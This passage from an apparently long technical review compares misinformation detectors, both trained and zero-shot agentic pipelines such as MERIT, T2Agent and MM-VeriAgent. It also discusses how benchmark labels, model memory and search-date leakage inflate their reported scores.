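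The domains were new to the trained parts of DAUD but probably not to GPT-4o mini, because the stories are older than the model and some may have been in its training data. Prior exposure can't explain all of DAUD's performance, since GPT-4o mini scored only 43 to 64 when prompted for verdicts directly. Testing on stories published after GPT-4o mini was trained would better separate the effect of the method from that of prior exposure.

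DAUD also needs users who have been active in both the old domains and the new one. Yang and colleagues leave the case without such users to future work. A platform with years of sharing records could use DAUD when a new subject appears, but a newsroom checking a post from an unknown account could not. DAUD has less data to use in the first minutes after publication, when hardly anyone has shared the story.

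### Looking for stable patterns in the replies

In *Invariant Subgraphs for Cross-Domain Fake News Detection via Causal Disentanglement* (ICWSM 2026), Gong, Sinnott and colleagues also use people's reactions but don't need to know who the users are. They represent each post and its replies and reposts as a graph that links each reply to the post it answers. They assume that whether a story is true affects how people respond, and that some of these responses are the same for every event while others depend on the event or platform.

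The detector CSDA gives every post and connection in the graph a score between 0 and 1. High scores mark the part that should be stable across events, and the rest is treated as "biased". Each part has its own encoder. One loss pulls together the stable parts of graphs with the same truth label, and another trains the biased part to capture event-specific cues. Once trained, CSDA bases its predictions only on the stable part.

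After training on general Twitter posts, CSDA correctly classified 71.3% of posts in a COVID-19 collection from Twitter, 70.1% in one from the Chinese platform Weibo, and 58.4% in PHEME. The best other detector on each collection scored 70.3%, 67.2% and 58.0%, respectively. CSDA's accuracy on the Twitter collection varied by about three points between training runs, so its one-point lead there is weak evidence that it is better. CSDA was also better at recognising true posts than false ones. On the Weibo collection, a text detector trained to use cues that work across domains was less accurate overall but had a higher F1 for misinformation, at 74.0% compared with CSDA's 65.5%.

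One of the published examples raises doubts about what the scores mean. The false post says that COVID-19 is deadlier than seasonal flu but doesn't spread as fast. A reply about South Korea's testing and death rate scored 0.39, while a suggestion about travel health cards scored 0.51. The first is at least relevant to whether the post is true, so we would expect it to score higher if CSDA had isolated evidence.

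Gong and colleagues found two reasons why the detectors they tested did badly on COVID-19 posts. The first was the shape of the reply trees, which were about four levels deep with nine posts per level in the training data, but about two levels deep and 19 posts wide for COVID-19. The second was that the encoded text had changed markedly. The way people react to falsehoods may therefore depend on the event, so it is risky to assume a stable pattern.

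Adding just 80 labelled posts from the new collection raised CSDA's accuracy from 71.3% to 77.2% on the Twitter COVID-19 data. On the Weibo collection, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 92.2% when the original training data also came from Weibo. As with CORE, labelling a first batch of new examples should probably come before building a more elaborate method that needs no labels.

### Matching the remedy to the shift

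Before choosing a remedy, a developer should find out which held-out test the detector fails. The table also includes remedies from earlier sections, and the last two rows apply to almost any detector.

| Remedy | Shift it addresses | Data it needs | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, as in UMFDet | Several known manipulation types in use together | Labelled examples of every type, from varied sources | New fakes resemble something in the pool | The detector learns which source supplies which label |
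| Explanations, as in REFORM | Known manipulations from new outlets, with a modest gain | An explanation for each training item | Reasons carry over better than traces of editing | A plausible explanation accompanies a wrong verdict |
| Written conflicts, as in CORE | New manipulation types | Fakes with the conflicting elements named | Every fake contains a conflict the model can recognise | Surprising true news looks false |
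| Adversarial bias removal, as in DAL | New websites or topics, where cues in the claim or documents change | Claims with documents, plus validation data from another source | Comparing claim and documents still works without the cues | It hides useful evidence |
| Reversed claims and paraphrases | Semantic shift | Edited claims, checked by people | Real edits resemble the training edits | The detector learns the editor's habits |
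| Neutral rewriting, as in SMF | Changes of style | A language model to rewrite every item | Rewriting preserves truth | The rewrite loses the false detail |
| Domain-shared features, as in DAUD | New subjects on the same platform | Several labelled domains and users active across them | Users behave in similar ways across subjects | New or inactive users provide no history |
| Stable reply patterns, as in CSDA | New events | Replies and reposts | Truth affects some reactions in the same way everywhere | Replies arrive late or spread in a different shape |
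| Fine-tuning on about 100 new examples | A new event or manipulation type that has already appeared | A small labelled sample of it | The sample is typical of what follows | An unusual sample misleads the detector |
| Fresh labels on old and new items | Concept shift | Repeated human judgments | Standards change slowly enough to follow | Labels are out of date before retraining ends |

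## Verifying without task training: zero-shot models and agents

Training a detector on a new kind of forgery can make it worse at detecting the old kinds. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned HAMMER on 1,000 items from MMFakeBench, its score on that benchmark rose from 44.1 to 72.4, but its score on DGM4, its original training dataset, fell from 83.2 to 63.2. FKA-Owl gained 32 points on MMFakeBench and lost 14 on DGM4. A platform that retrains its detector for each new kind of forgery may therefore have to retrain on the old kinds too. The alternative is to leave a large pretrained model unchanged, describe the task in words and let it look things up.

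### Why a pretrained model might do better

A model that hasn't trained on a benchmark's labels can't have learned from them that weekday names signal a true article. With a search tool, it can also check facts that no training set contains. For example, an old council announcement might give the planned opening date, which would show that the caption "Mayor Brandt opens the Lesk footbridge a year late" is false.

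Liu and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They ran six existing detectors on MMFakeBench without fine-tuning, and macro F1 ranged from 23.8 to 43.0. A combination of three scored 47.6, not far above the 41.2 from always answering "false". GPT-4V, with a single prompt and no training on the task, scored 72.3. If the scores after fine-tuning are also macro F1, HAMMER needed about a thousand labelled examples to match GPT-4V, and FKA-Owl needed somewhat fewer.

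A benchmark can still influence a zero-shot system. Developers can use their knowledge of the benchmark when they write the instructions, choose the tools and set the thresholds. The pretrained model's training data may also include some of the benchmark's items.

### MMD-Agent's fixed sequence

Most recent systems are agentic pipelines, in which a model splits verification into steps and calls tools. MMD-Agent, which Liu and colleagues published with MMFakeBench, follows a fixed order. It identifies the main people and things in the text, looks them up on Wikipedia and judges whether the text is true. Then it checks the image for anything that conflicts with fact or common sense, and finally it compares the image with the text. It labels each image-text pair as original, false text, false image or mismatch.

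Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this design on LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open vision-language model. Splitting the task into three steps raised the model's four-way macro F1 from 25.7 to 36.0, and adding written reasoning and lookups raised it to 49.9. Without Wikipedia, the score fell to 43.8, and the F1 for false text fell from 37.6 to 18.0. The full pipeline took 49 seconds per item, compared with six for a single prompt.

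On GPT-4V, the benefit depends on the question.

| GPT-4V, macro F1 | Single prompt | MMD-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers, validation set | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| Four answers, test set | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| True or false, validation set | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| True or false, test set | 74.2 | 72.8 |

MMD-Agent made GPT-4V much better at naming what was wrong with an item, but hardly better at noticing that something was wrong. Naming the problem helps a moderator know where to look, but it doesn't help a platform decide which posts to flag. A large gain in a four-way score may therefore mean little for flagging.

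### How MERIT checks an item

MERIT, which Shopnil and colleagues first released in 2025 as MIRAGE, also checks the image, the text and whether they match, but it searches the web instead of only Wikipedia. Its four modules all run on GPT-4o mini, each with different instructions.

The image module looks for evidence that software generated or altered the picture, such as warped hands, garbled signs and impossible shadows. Its instructions also list surreal combinations as suspicious, such as "clown in bathroom mirror". It answers yes or no, with a confidence between 0 and 1. These instructions suit MMFakeBench, where many false images show something absurd, like the Queen's face in the Thames. A crack neatly painted into a photo of the Lesk footbridge is neither absurd nor clumsy, so the module could easily miss it.

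The matching module decides whether the picture clearly shows the subject of the headline, shows something related, or shows something else. The middle answer, "partial", is common for honest news with stock pictures, so the module uses its confidence to separate two cases. A confidence of 0.7 or more suggests that the picture shows the right subject with some details missing, while a lower confidence suggests that the subject may be wrong.

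The claim module works in three rounds of up to three questions each. For the headline about the late opening, it might first ask whether Brandt opened the bridge on 3 May. In the second round, it could ask when the council had planned to open it, and in the third, it would try to settle anything still unclear. For each question, the module retrieves up to five results from the search engine DuckDuckGo and writes a short answer with citations and a confidence score. After removing repeated questions, MERIT made about 4.4 searches per item. The language model cost about $16 per thousand items, but processing them took hours.

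The final module, the judge, combines these findings. Its rules allow the answer "not misinformation" only if the claim is accurate, the picture matches reasonably well and the image seems genuine. This makes the system cautious, because a true item has to pass every check. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejected 10% of true items, the share that failed at least one would be

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

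Adding a check to a system with this rule will usually catch more false items and wrongly flag more true ones.

The claim module receives the headline but not the picture, which limits what its searches can reveal. Suppose someone pairs the ribbon caption with the photograph of Brandt at the courthouse. A search would confirm that Brandt opened the footbridge, since the caption is true. Only the matching module could detect the mismatch, and it might miss it because the photograph shows the right person outside a public building.

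### What each module contributes

The validation set of MMFakeBench has 300 items with false text, 100 with a false image, 300 mismatches and 300 true items. Shopnil and colleagues ran MERIT on all of them, then removed the image module and the claim module in turn. The table gives the share of each kind that the system correctly classified as true or false.

| | Full MERIT | No image module | No web search |
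|---|---|---|---|
| False image | 92.0% | 56.0% | 92.0% |
| False text | 84.3% | 80.7% | 68.7% |
| Mismatch | 69.7% | 68.0% | 67.3% |
| True item | 65.7% | 63.0% | 76.3% |

MERIT caught 92 false images, 36 of them because of its image module. Web search helped it catch another 47 items with false text but only seven mismatches, as expected, because it doesn't search for the image. Mismatches are the hardest kind for MERIT to catch, and neither module helps much with them.

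Web search also made MERIT wrongly flag another 32 true items. Shopnil and colleagues give the example of a genuine article about Northwestern University's win in the Gator Bowl, a football game. The searches found little about the game, and MERIT treated the lack of coverage as a reason to doubt the article. It could make the same mistake with most true stories about a town like Lesk.

Weak matches between picture and text caused 61% of the 103 false alarms. In one case, the system flagged an honest report about a beached whale because the photograph showed a whale but couldn't confirm the location. The first release doesn't test the system without the matching module, so we can't weigh the number of mismatches that module catches against these false alarms.

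### The same results under different scores

Whether web search improves MERIT depends on the score. The table below adds three rows to the earlier comparison of full MERIT and its judge alone, using the same 700 false and 300 true items. One new row is for MMD-Agent, which Shopnil and colleagues ran on GPT-4o mini for the current version of their paper. The last column uses the same rates to estimate what share of flags would be correct on a feed where 5% of items are false.

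| | False items flagged | True items let through | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Correct flags at 5% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MERIT | 554 | 197 | 81.7% | 72.4% | 11% |
| No image module | 502 | 189 | 76.5% | 67.4% | 9% |
| No web search | 500 | 229 | 78.7% | 73.9% | 14% |
| Judge only | 700 | 8 | 82.7% | 51.3% | 5% |
| MMD-Agent | 511 | 214 | 78.8% | 72.2% | 12% |

The judge's tendency to flag nearly everything is weak evidence about GPT-4o mini's own ability. The judge has to find three things in order before it can accept an item, and without the other modules it has no findings. Asking GPT-4o mini directly would be a fairer test of what the pipeline adds.

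MERIT's balanced accuracy is 1.5 points higher without web search, a difference too small on 1,000 items to show that search does harm overall. But removing search changes the errors enough to matter in practice. Out of 1,000 posts of which 50 are false, MERIT would miss about four more false posts and wrongly flag about 100 fewer true ones. A platform that sends flags to a small team of moderators might prefer that. A newsroom looking for false claims would probably want to keep search, since it catches many false texts that the other modules miss.

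MERIT's lead nearly disappears when it is compared with MMD-Agent running on the same model. MERIT caught 43 more false items but also wrongly flagged 17 more true ones, so the two systems have about the same balanced accuracy. MERIT's F1 is higher because it flags more items.

MERIT has a clearer lead on AUC, with 0.777 to MMD-Agent's 0.723. But AUC equals balanced accuracy when it is calculated from yes-or-no answers, and MMD-Agent's AUC is almost the same as its balanced accuracy of 72.2%. MMD-Agent may therefore have produced few scores between yes and no, in which case part of MERIT's lead comes from its graded confidence scores. Graded scores are still useful, because a platform can raise the flagging threshold when moderators are overloaded.

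The results held up on 5,000 items from the test set, where MERIT's accuracy was 75.1% and its F1 was 81.4%. If the sample had the usual mix of true and false items, these figures imply that MERIT caught about 78% of false items and let through 68% of true ones. So the instructions don't seem to fit the validation items too closely. They could still fit MMFakeBench as a whole too closely, since the same methods produced the fakes in both sets.

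MERIT's first release also concluded that the method "can match supervised detector performance without domain-specific training", but its results table included no supervised detector, only GPT-4V with a single prompt and with MMD-Agent. The fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues allows a rough comparison, assuming its scores are also macro F1. MERIT's macro F1 of about 71.5% is close to HAMMER's 72.4 after 1,000 examples and nearly five points below FKA-Owl's 76.2. MERIT's results don't establish the conclusion, though it may be roughly right when the supervised detector has few labelled examples.

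### Choosing the next check

MERIT and MMD-Agent plan in advance which kinds of checks to make. *T2Agent* (Cui, Zou and colleagues, 2026) chooses them as it goes, using Monte Carlo tree search. The search tree has a branch for each possible problem: false text, a false image, or a mismatch between the two. A vision-language model first estimates which problem is most likely. T2Agent then repeatedly picks a branch, chooses a tool such as web search, reads the result and scores the investigation's progress.

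The system picks the branch with the highest value of

V / (N + 1) + C √( ln(P + 1) / (N + 1) )

where V is the branch's score so far, N is how often the system has visited it, P is how often it has visited the parent, and C controls how much it favours neglected branches. With C = 1, the second term for an unvisited branch is 0.83 when P is 1 and 1.55 when P is 10. A branch that seemed unpromising will therefore get its turn eventually, but the system doesn't have to try every branch before returning to a good one, as it would under the usual form of the rule.

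If one branch finds with high confidence that something is false, T2Agent stops and calls the item false. Otherwise, it combines the branches. Each gives a probability pᵢ that its part is false, and the score for "real" is

p(real) = [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

Suppose the text, image and matching branches give probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The score for "real" is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4)^(1/3) = 0.66, which is higher than the matching branch's 0.6, so the item passes. If the matching branch gives 0.7 instead, the score for "real" falls to 0.60 and the answer becomes "mismatch". Without the cube root, the score in the first case would be 0.29 and the item would fail. Taking the root keeps a true item from looking false just because there are several checks.

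On the four-way task, replacing MMD-Agent with T2Agent raised macro F1 from 61.4 to 75.9 with GPT-4o and from 47.8 to 63.1 with GPT-4o mini. Most of the gain seems to come from tree search. On GPT-4.1 nano, a still smaller model, MMD-Agent scored 39.8, extra tools alone gave 41.3, tree search alone gave 53.5, and both together gave 56.8. Running the benchmark on GPT-4o cost $344 with MMD-Agent and $1,637 with T2Agent. With GPT-4o mini, T2Agent cost $129 and still scored slightly higher than MMD-Agent on GPT-4o.

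Cui and colleagues call T2Agent training-free, and they don't change any of the model's weights. But they need labelled examples to choose its tools for each benchmark, because they add one tool at a time and keep those that raise accuracy. For MMFakeBench, they added Google search and a tool that identifies objects in pictures. Developers who use this method should choose tools using examples that aren't in the final test, and should expect to need some labelled examples before using the system on a new kind of forgery.

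A second benchmark, AMG, contains real news and five kinds of fake news. T2Agent on GPT-4o classified 57.9% of the test items correctly, compared with 30.6% for MMD-Agent. But 575 of the 973 items are real, so always answering "real" would score 59.1%. T2Agent's macro F1 of 51.0 shows that it can tell many of the fakes apart, since always answering "real" would give about 12. Its accuracy and macro F1 don't show how many of the items it mislabels are real.

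### Making several attempts

The same model can give different answers when it tries an item again. *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentM3D, which uses this variation by making up to five attempts at each check and keeping the best. It checks the text first, then the image, then whether the two match, and stops as soon as it finds a problem.

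To choose among the attempts, a separate reward model scores how good each answer and its reasoning seem. Reward models usually learn from general questions and instructions, so a fluent but wrong explanation can score well. AgentM3D therefore adds a text critic, which receives the output of a tool that looks for logical contradictions, and an image critic, which receives the output of a forgery detector. A planning step decides whether an item needs several attempts, and it chose several for 69% of the items in MMFakeBench.

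The stopping rule ends the comparison once the best attempt's score is far enough above the average of the next ones. As published, the system applies this rule only after generating, scoring and sorting all five attempts, and then picks the highest-scoring one regardless, so the rule could not save much time or change the answer. Yet Jiang and colleagues found that removing it made the system much slower, so their program probably stops earlier than described.

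All the systems used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card. The second benchmark in the table combines 900 items from three other datasets, including VERITE.

| Four-way accuracy, Qwen3-VL-8B | MMFakeBench | Combined benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 46.9% | 33.6% |
| Single prompt, best of five | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| T2Agent | 54.3% | 36.2% |
| MMD-Agent | 59.4% | 43.3% |
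| MMD-Agent, best of five | 60.1% | 42.3% |
| AgentM3D | 62.0% | 48.1% |

Extra attempts barely helped without the critics. More surprisingly, T2Agent did worse than MMD-Agent, the reverse of what Cui and colleagues found with OpenAI's models. Qwen3-VL-8B may be worse than those models at scoring its own investigations, and T2Agent's tree search depends on those scores. The rerun may also have used different tools or settings. Either way, a developer can't assume a pipeline's advantage will carry over to another model.

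AgentM3D's 2.6-point lead over MMD-Agent on MMFakeBench is small for 1,000 items. Its 4.8-point lead on the combined benchmark is more convincing, and it had similar leads on both benchmarks when it used a slightly smaller Qwen model.

Every system scored lower on the combined benchmark, by 14 points for AgentM3D and 16 for MMD-Agent. These systems weren't trained on either dataset, so the drop can't come from fitting the first one, as it could for a trained detector. The combined items may be harder, or the systems' instructions may suit them less well. Liu and colleagues wrote MMD-Agent's instructions for the categories in MMFakeBench, and AgentM3D uses a similar sequence. Rewriting the instructions for the combined benchmark, using a few separate items as a guide, would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

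### Comparing a post with similar posts

*MRAFnd* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns among posts instead of searching for facts. It uses CLIP to find the five posts in an unlabelled collection that are most similar to the new post. A language model reads them in order and notes suspicious patterns, then does the same in reverse order so that the first post doesn't have too much influence. Two "analysts" each judge the new post using a different set of notes, and if they disagree, an "arbiter" decides.

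All these parts use LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small vision-language model. Accuracy rose from the plain model's 80.3% to 86.3% on Weibo-21, a collection of Chinese social media posts, and from 68.3% to 73.6% on GossipCop. On Weibo, an older collection, removing the retrieved posts lowered macro F1 by 3.3 points, about half of the gain.

The retrieved posts need no labels, so the method can work as soon as a platform has collected some. But the similar posts could all repeat the same rumour, and the system cannot look up whether it is true. The method also assumes that new falsehoods reuse old tactics, so it would have nothing useful to retrieve for a manipulation type that has never appeared before. A good test would fill the collection with posts from before a new tactic appeared, then measure how many examples of that tactic the system catches.

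### Learning from labels again

Other systems keep the agentic design but use labelled examples to improve it. *Verification-Notebook Learning for Source-Aware Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Tan, 2026) uses them to change only the model's instructions. GPT-4o classifies labelled items while writing out its reasoning. Another copy of the model, the "editor", compares the answers with the labels and writes short general lessons in a notebook. The method develops several notebooks in parallel and keeps the one that works best on separate validation items. That notebook then becomes a fixed part of the prompt.

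One of the lessons came from the caption "Black Canary is real", about a comic-book character. GPT-4o had labeled the item a mismatch because the picture didn't fit, but the correct label was false text. The lesson was to check whether a caption is true before checking whether it matches the picture. This helps with MMFakeBench's four categories but not with deciding whether to flag the post, because both labels mean that the item is false. Another lesson, that a Wall Street sign is an acceptable illustration for a story about an investment company, is more useful for that decision because it might prevent some of MERIT's false alarms on stock pictures.

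Tan used 700 labelled items to write the lessons, 300 to choose among notebooks and 2,000 others for the test. In one run, the chosen notebook had only 22 notes.

| GPT-4o, four answers | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Short prompt | 45.2 |
| MMD-Agent | 57.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 63.4 |
| Detailed prompt with Wikipedia | 65.2 |
| Detailed prompt with Wikipedia and three similar labelled items | 67.8 |
| Notebook without Wikipedia | 70.2 |
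| Notebook with Wikipedia | 73.2 |

The detailed prompt, which defines the four answers and has the model check the text, the image and whether they match separately, scored 18 points higher than the short one. It also beat MMD-Agent while using only a single call to the model. So part of newer agents' advantage over MMD-Agent could come from clearer instructions rather than a better method of investigation.

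Adding the notebook to the detailed prompt with Wikipedia gained a further eight points. Since its lessons come from MMFakeBench's labels, this is a supervised method even though GPT-4o's weights don't change. The lessons could just as easily describe the benchmark's conventions as good ways of checking news. But people can read all 22 notes and delete the ones that apply only to the benchmark, which they can't do with a trained detector's weights. Testing the notebook on VERITE would show how many of the lessons are generally useful.

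*MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the model itself. Li and colleagues chose nine tools by testing each on labelled MMFakeBench items. Some made a large difference. For example, on an equal mix of mismatched and true image-text pairs, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 53% to 92% when a captioning model described the picture. HAMMER and FKA-Owl scored below 50% on the same pairs, so the researchers left them out.

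They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose among the tools. They first trained it to imitate 8,000 example investigations by GPT-5 mini, then used reinforcement learning on another 2,000 items, with four attempts at each. An attempt earned 0.3 points for the right true-or-false answer, 2 for the right category, up to 2 more for citing the right evidence, and 0.3 for a valid format. Because the tools are slow, the researchers ran them in advance and stored the outputs, which cut the time per item from 40 seconds to 6.5.

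| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Four-way accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single prompt | 34.3% |
| MMD-Agent | 41.3% |
| Nine tools, no training | 26.0% |
| Nine tools, imitation of 8,000 examples | 59.6% |
| Nine tools, imitation of 10,000 examples | 59.8% |
| Nine tools, imitation of 8,000 and practice on 2,000 | 70.4% |

The small model performed worse with tools until it was trained to use them. The last two rows use the same 10,000 items, so the ten-point difference must come from practice, not extra data. Li and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a genuine strategy for using tools. Removing the captioning tool lowered accuracy to 58.3%, which supports this conclusion. But the model may also have learned what MMFakeBench's false items look like. Training it on the same 10,000 items without tools would help separate these explanations.

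MM-VeriAgent is a supervised detector with tools, and it scored 70.4% on new items from MMFakeBench, the benchmark it was trained on. Li and colleagues tested it on no other benchmark and acknowledge that its performance on unfamiliar forgeries is unknown, so it needs the same held-out tests as HAMMER or CORE. They also note that adding a new type of falsehood would mean testing the tools and training the model again, which zero-shot systems were supposed to make unnecessary.

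The published claim that MM-VeriAgent has the best true-or-false F1, at 85.1%, is unreliable. On 700 false and 300 true items, its accuracy of 83.2% would require an ordinary F1 of at least 86.4% or a macro F1 of at most 82.2%, and 85.1% is consistent with neither. Accuracy is the safer comparison, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on it, at 86.7%, with a single prompt and no tools.

### Comparing like with like

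Differences in scores between papers often come more from the models used than from the methods. MMD-Agent is the only system that appears with nearly every model, so the table shows how much each later system's score differs from MMD-Agent's on the same model and items.

| System | Model | MMD-Agent, four-way macro F1 | New system | Use of benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2Agent | GPT-4o | 61.4 | 75.9 | Choosing tools |
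| T2Agent | GPT-4o mini | 47.8 | 63.1 | Choosing tools |
| T2Agent, rerun by Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.2 | 54.0 | Choosing tools, in the original method |
| AgentM3D | Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.2 | 62.6 | Comparing settings |
| Verification-Notebook Learning | GPT-4o | 57.3 | 73.2 | Writing and choosing notes, 1,000 items |
| MM-VeriAgent | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.5 | 71.5 | Training, 10,000 items |

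MERIT is missing because its published scores are for true-or-false answers. T2Agent and the notebook both use GPT-4o, but they were tested on different items, and MMD-Agent scored four points lower on the notebook's. Their gains over MMD-Agent are almost the same, at 14.5 and 15.9 points, so there is no good reason to rank one above the other. AgentM3D has the smallest gain and uses labels the least. This fits the suspicion that some of the larger gains come from learning the benchmark, though the models differ too.

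Newer models have also made some of the pipelines less necessary. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's latest model, chose the right one of four answers for 71.8% of items with a single prompt, slightly more than MM-VeriAgent after all its training. Tools can still help a capable model. GPT-5 mini's true-or-false accuracy was 78.6% with a single prompt, 82.1% with MMD-Agent and 85.7% with MM-VeriAgent's nine tools. On the four-way question, which tests how well a model explains its flags, the nine tools did worse than MMD-Agent, at 57.1% compared with 65.2%.

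A developer considering one of these systems should first write a detailed prompt for the model they plan to use, and run it with and without search on a few hundred of their own items. They should choose an agent that costs five or ten times as much only if it beats that prompt, and should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

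## Testing zero-shot systems, and choosing between them and trained detectors

A zero-shot system can still lose accuracy when the material it checks changes. Its accuracy may depend on how a photograph looks, on whether the news was covered in the model's general training data, or on finding a web page that settles the question. You can't see these dependencies in a single benchmark score, just as you can't see a trained detector's shortcuts in one.

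### Restyled pictures and rewritten captions

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Away from Truth*, tested what happens when people use generative tools to produce new versions of news items. Their benchmark, DriftBench, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026 and has 16,000 image-text pairs in eight groups. Two groups come directly from NewsCLIPpings, one with true pairs and one with captions paired with the wrong photographs. For the other six, GPT-4o reworded or falsified captions, and an image generator restyled the photographs or illustrated the false captions.

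The table shows what happened when only the photograph changed. The first three systems are general vision-language models, and the other three were built to detect misinformation.

| Original → restyled photograph | Accuracy | True pairs accepted | False pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83% → 64% | 76% → 36% | 91% → 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% → 72% | 89% → 54% | 88% → 91% |
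| Qwen-VL | 74% → 64% | 91% → 63% | 56% → 65% |
| CMIE | 91% → 72% | 94% → 73% | 88% → 72% |
| SNIFFER | 84% → 74% | 93% → 76% | 76% → 71% |
| LEMMA | 80% → 69% | 93% → 83% | 67% → 55% |

The general models lost accuracy because they rejected more true pairs. But DriftBench labels a true caption as real news even when a generated picture has replaced its photograph. If someone ran the ribbon photograph through an image generator, the result would show a woman who resembles Ana Brandt beside a bridge that may not exist. A system that flagged this picture would arguably be right. Part of the drop therefore comes from how DriftBench labels these pairs, and a developer should decide how to treat generated illustrations before running the test.

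Rewording true captions lowered acceptance by at most 5.5 points. Invented items, which paired a false caption with a picture generated to suit it, were much harder to judge. Claude flagged 76% of them and GPT-4o mini 64%, but the three purpose-built systems flagged only 18% to 26%. Nobody would dispute that these items are false, but the picture matches the caption, so a system has no mismatch to find.

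DriftBench can't show how much retrieved evidence helps, because even the general models received the titles of web pages that contained the image. The purpose-built systems, which make more use of retrieval, lost 13 points of accuracy on restyled photographs, compared with 15 for the general models. Testing every system with and without search, on the original and restyled versions of each item, would show whether the loss comes from the picture or the search results.

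Li and colleagues also added fabricated evidence to the search results. Accuracy fell further for all six systems, slightly for some and severely for others. They conclude that purpose-built systems resist this better, but one of the three lost as much as the worst general model. (The main table for this experiment repeats the figures for restyled photographs. The appendix has the correct ones.)

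### What the model already remembers

A model may recognise an old claim from its training data without checking it. To reduce this problem, *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,400 posts from X dated January 2024 to April 2025, after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. BBC journalists or X's Community Notes had flagged half of the posts as false. The true half came from CNN, Fox News, the *Guardian* and the BBC, and their topics and pictures were chosen to resemble those of the false posts.

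| GPT-4o accuracy | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes and Reuters fact-checks | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| NewsCLIPpings | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| VERITE | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| XFacta | 70.5% | 89.5% |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the high scores on older datasets to memory. The errors on XFacta are consistent with this. When GPT-4o was given no evidence, it flagged 90% of the false posts but accepted only 51% of the true ones, so it seems to have treated unfamiliar news as suspicious. But memory can't fully explain the high scores, because a model can recognise many of the NewsCLIPpings mismatches by looking at the picture.

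XFacta will go out of date in the same way, since newer models have probably trained on text about 2024. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on ten newer claims, from 2025 and 2026, all false. The models rejected most of these claims, but they could be rejecting anything unfamiliar, and the test had no true claims from the same period to rule that out.

Before using an event as new test material, a developer can ask the model what information it has about the event. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) did this for 20 events and kept only the eight that the model had no information about. Even then, the model had some basis for judging most claims about one of the eight, the 2024 World Economic Forum, because the conspiracy theories were older than the event. The model's answers can also be wrong, so the developer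 should run the test items with search switched off as well.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much a model relies on memory by hiding the names, places and dates in claims. They gave 2,554 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset to Qwen3-14B without any evidence. Hiding these details lowered accuracy only from 71% to 68%, but the share of true claims that the model accepted fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell so little because the model also rejected more of the false claims.

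Hiding names also removes information, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before most of the claims. GPT-2-XL accepted more true claims when the names were hidden, so they attribute most of Qwen's loss to memory. But GPT-2-XL is too weak to show how a capable model without these memories would behave. The masking software also made mistakes, such as replacing "COVID-19" with a marker for a person. This produced a claim about a vaccine to fight a person, which a capable model might reject regardless of what it remembered.

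### Which searches helped

XFacta is also useful for choosing a system's design. Xiao and colleagues compared different searches on 240 posts, using GPT-4o.

| Search | Accuracy | True posts accepted | False posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% |
| Caption, to find text | 87.1% | 97.5% | 76.7% |
| Image, to find pages that contain it | 77.9% | 70.0% | 85.8% |
| Questions written by the model, to find text | 77.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

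Searching for the caption helped most overall, but it made GPT-4o miss more false posts. As with the courthouse photograph, a search can confirm a true caption while the system overlooks the wrong picture. Searching with questions GPT-4o had written made it miss even more, lowering the share of false posts it flagged from 94% to 60%. MERIT's claim module could have the same problem.

The best design searched with both the caption and the image, and had GPT-4o assess each kind of evidence separately before combining the two. It accepted 92% of true posts and flagged 91% of false ones. When the model assessed all the evidence at once, it accepted 98% of true posts but flagged only 78% of false ones. Filtering out unreliable websites raised accuracy by about one percentage point, or three posts, which is too few to show that filtering helps.

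These results probably overstate how well search works on ordinary true posts. All the true posts in XFacta come from four large news organisations, so other outlets have usually covered the same story. A true post from a smaller outlet, such as the *Lesk Courier*, would be much harder to confirm.

### Keeping the published answer out of the search

A fact-checking system used by a platform succeeds when it finds a published fact-check. But in a test on old claims, the system can copy the published verdict, and its score is then a poor measure of how well it judges claims that nobody has checked yet. Developers should run the test with and without access to published fact-checks and report both scores.

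Blocking fact-checking websites is the easiest precaution. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) blocked more than 150 of them. But newspapers also report fact-checkers' verdicts, so it also limited searches to pages published before the claim. *ClaimCheck* (2025), a system built on small language models, used the same date limit.

Search engines' date filters don't reliably exclude later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested them on nearly 400 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Important later information appeared for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and the results revealed the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively. This can happen when, for example, an old page has been updated or has links to newer stories in its margin. The rate of leakage may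 be different for fact-checking, but the causes would be the same.

A safer method is to save the search results on the day a claim appears and use the saved copies in every later test. For old claims, developers have to work out when each page was published, which is difficult. Lu and Setiawan found a trustworthy date for only 40% of the documents in AVeriTeC, and 19% of those were dated after the claim.

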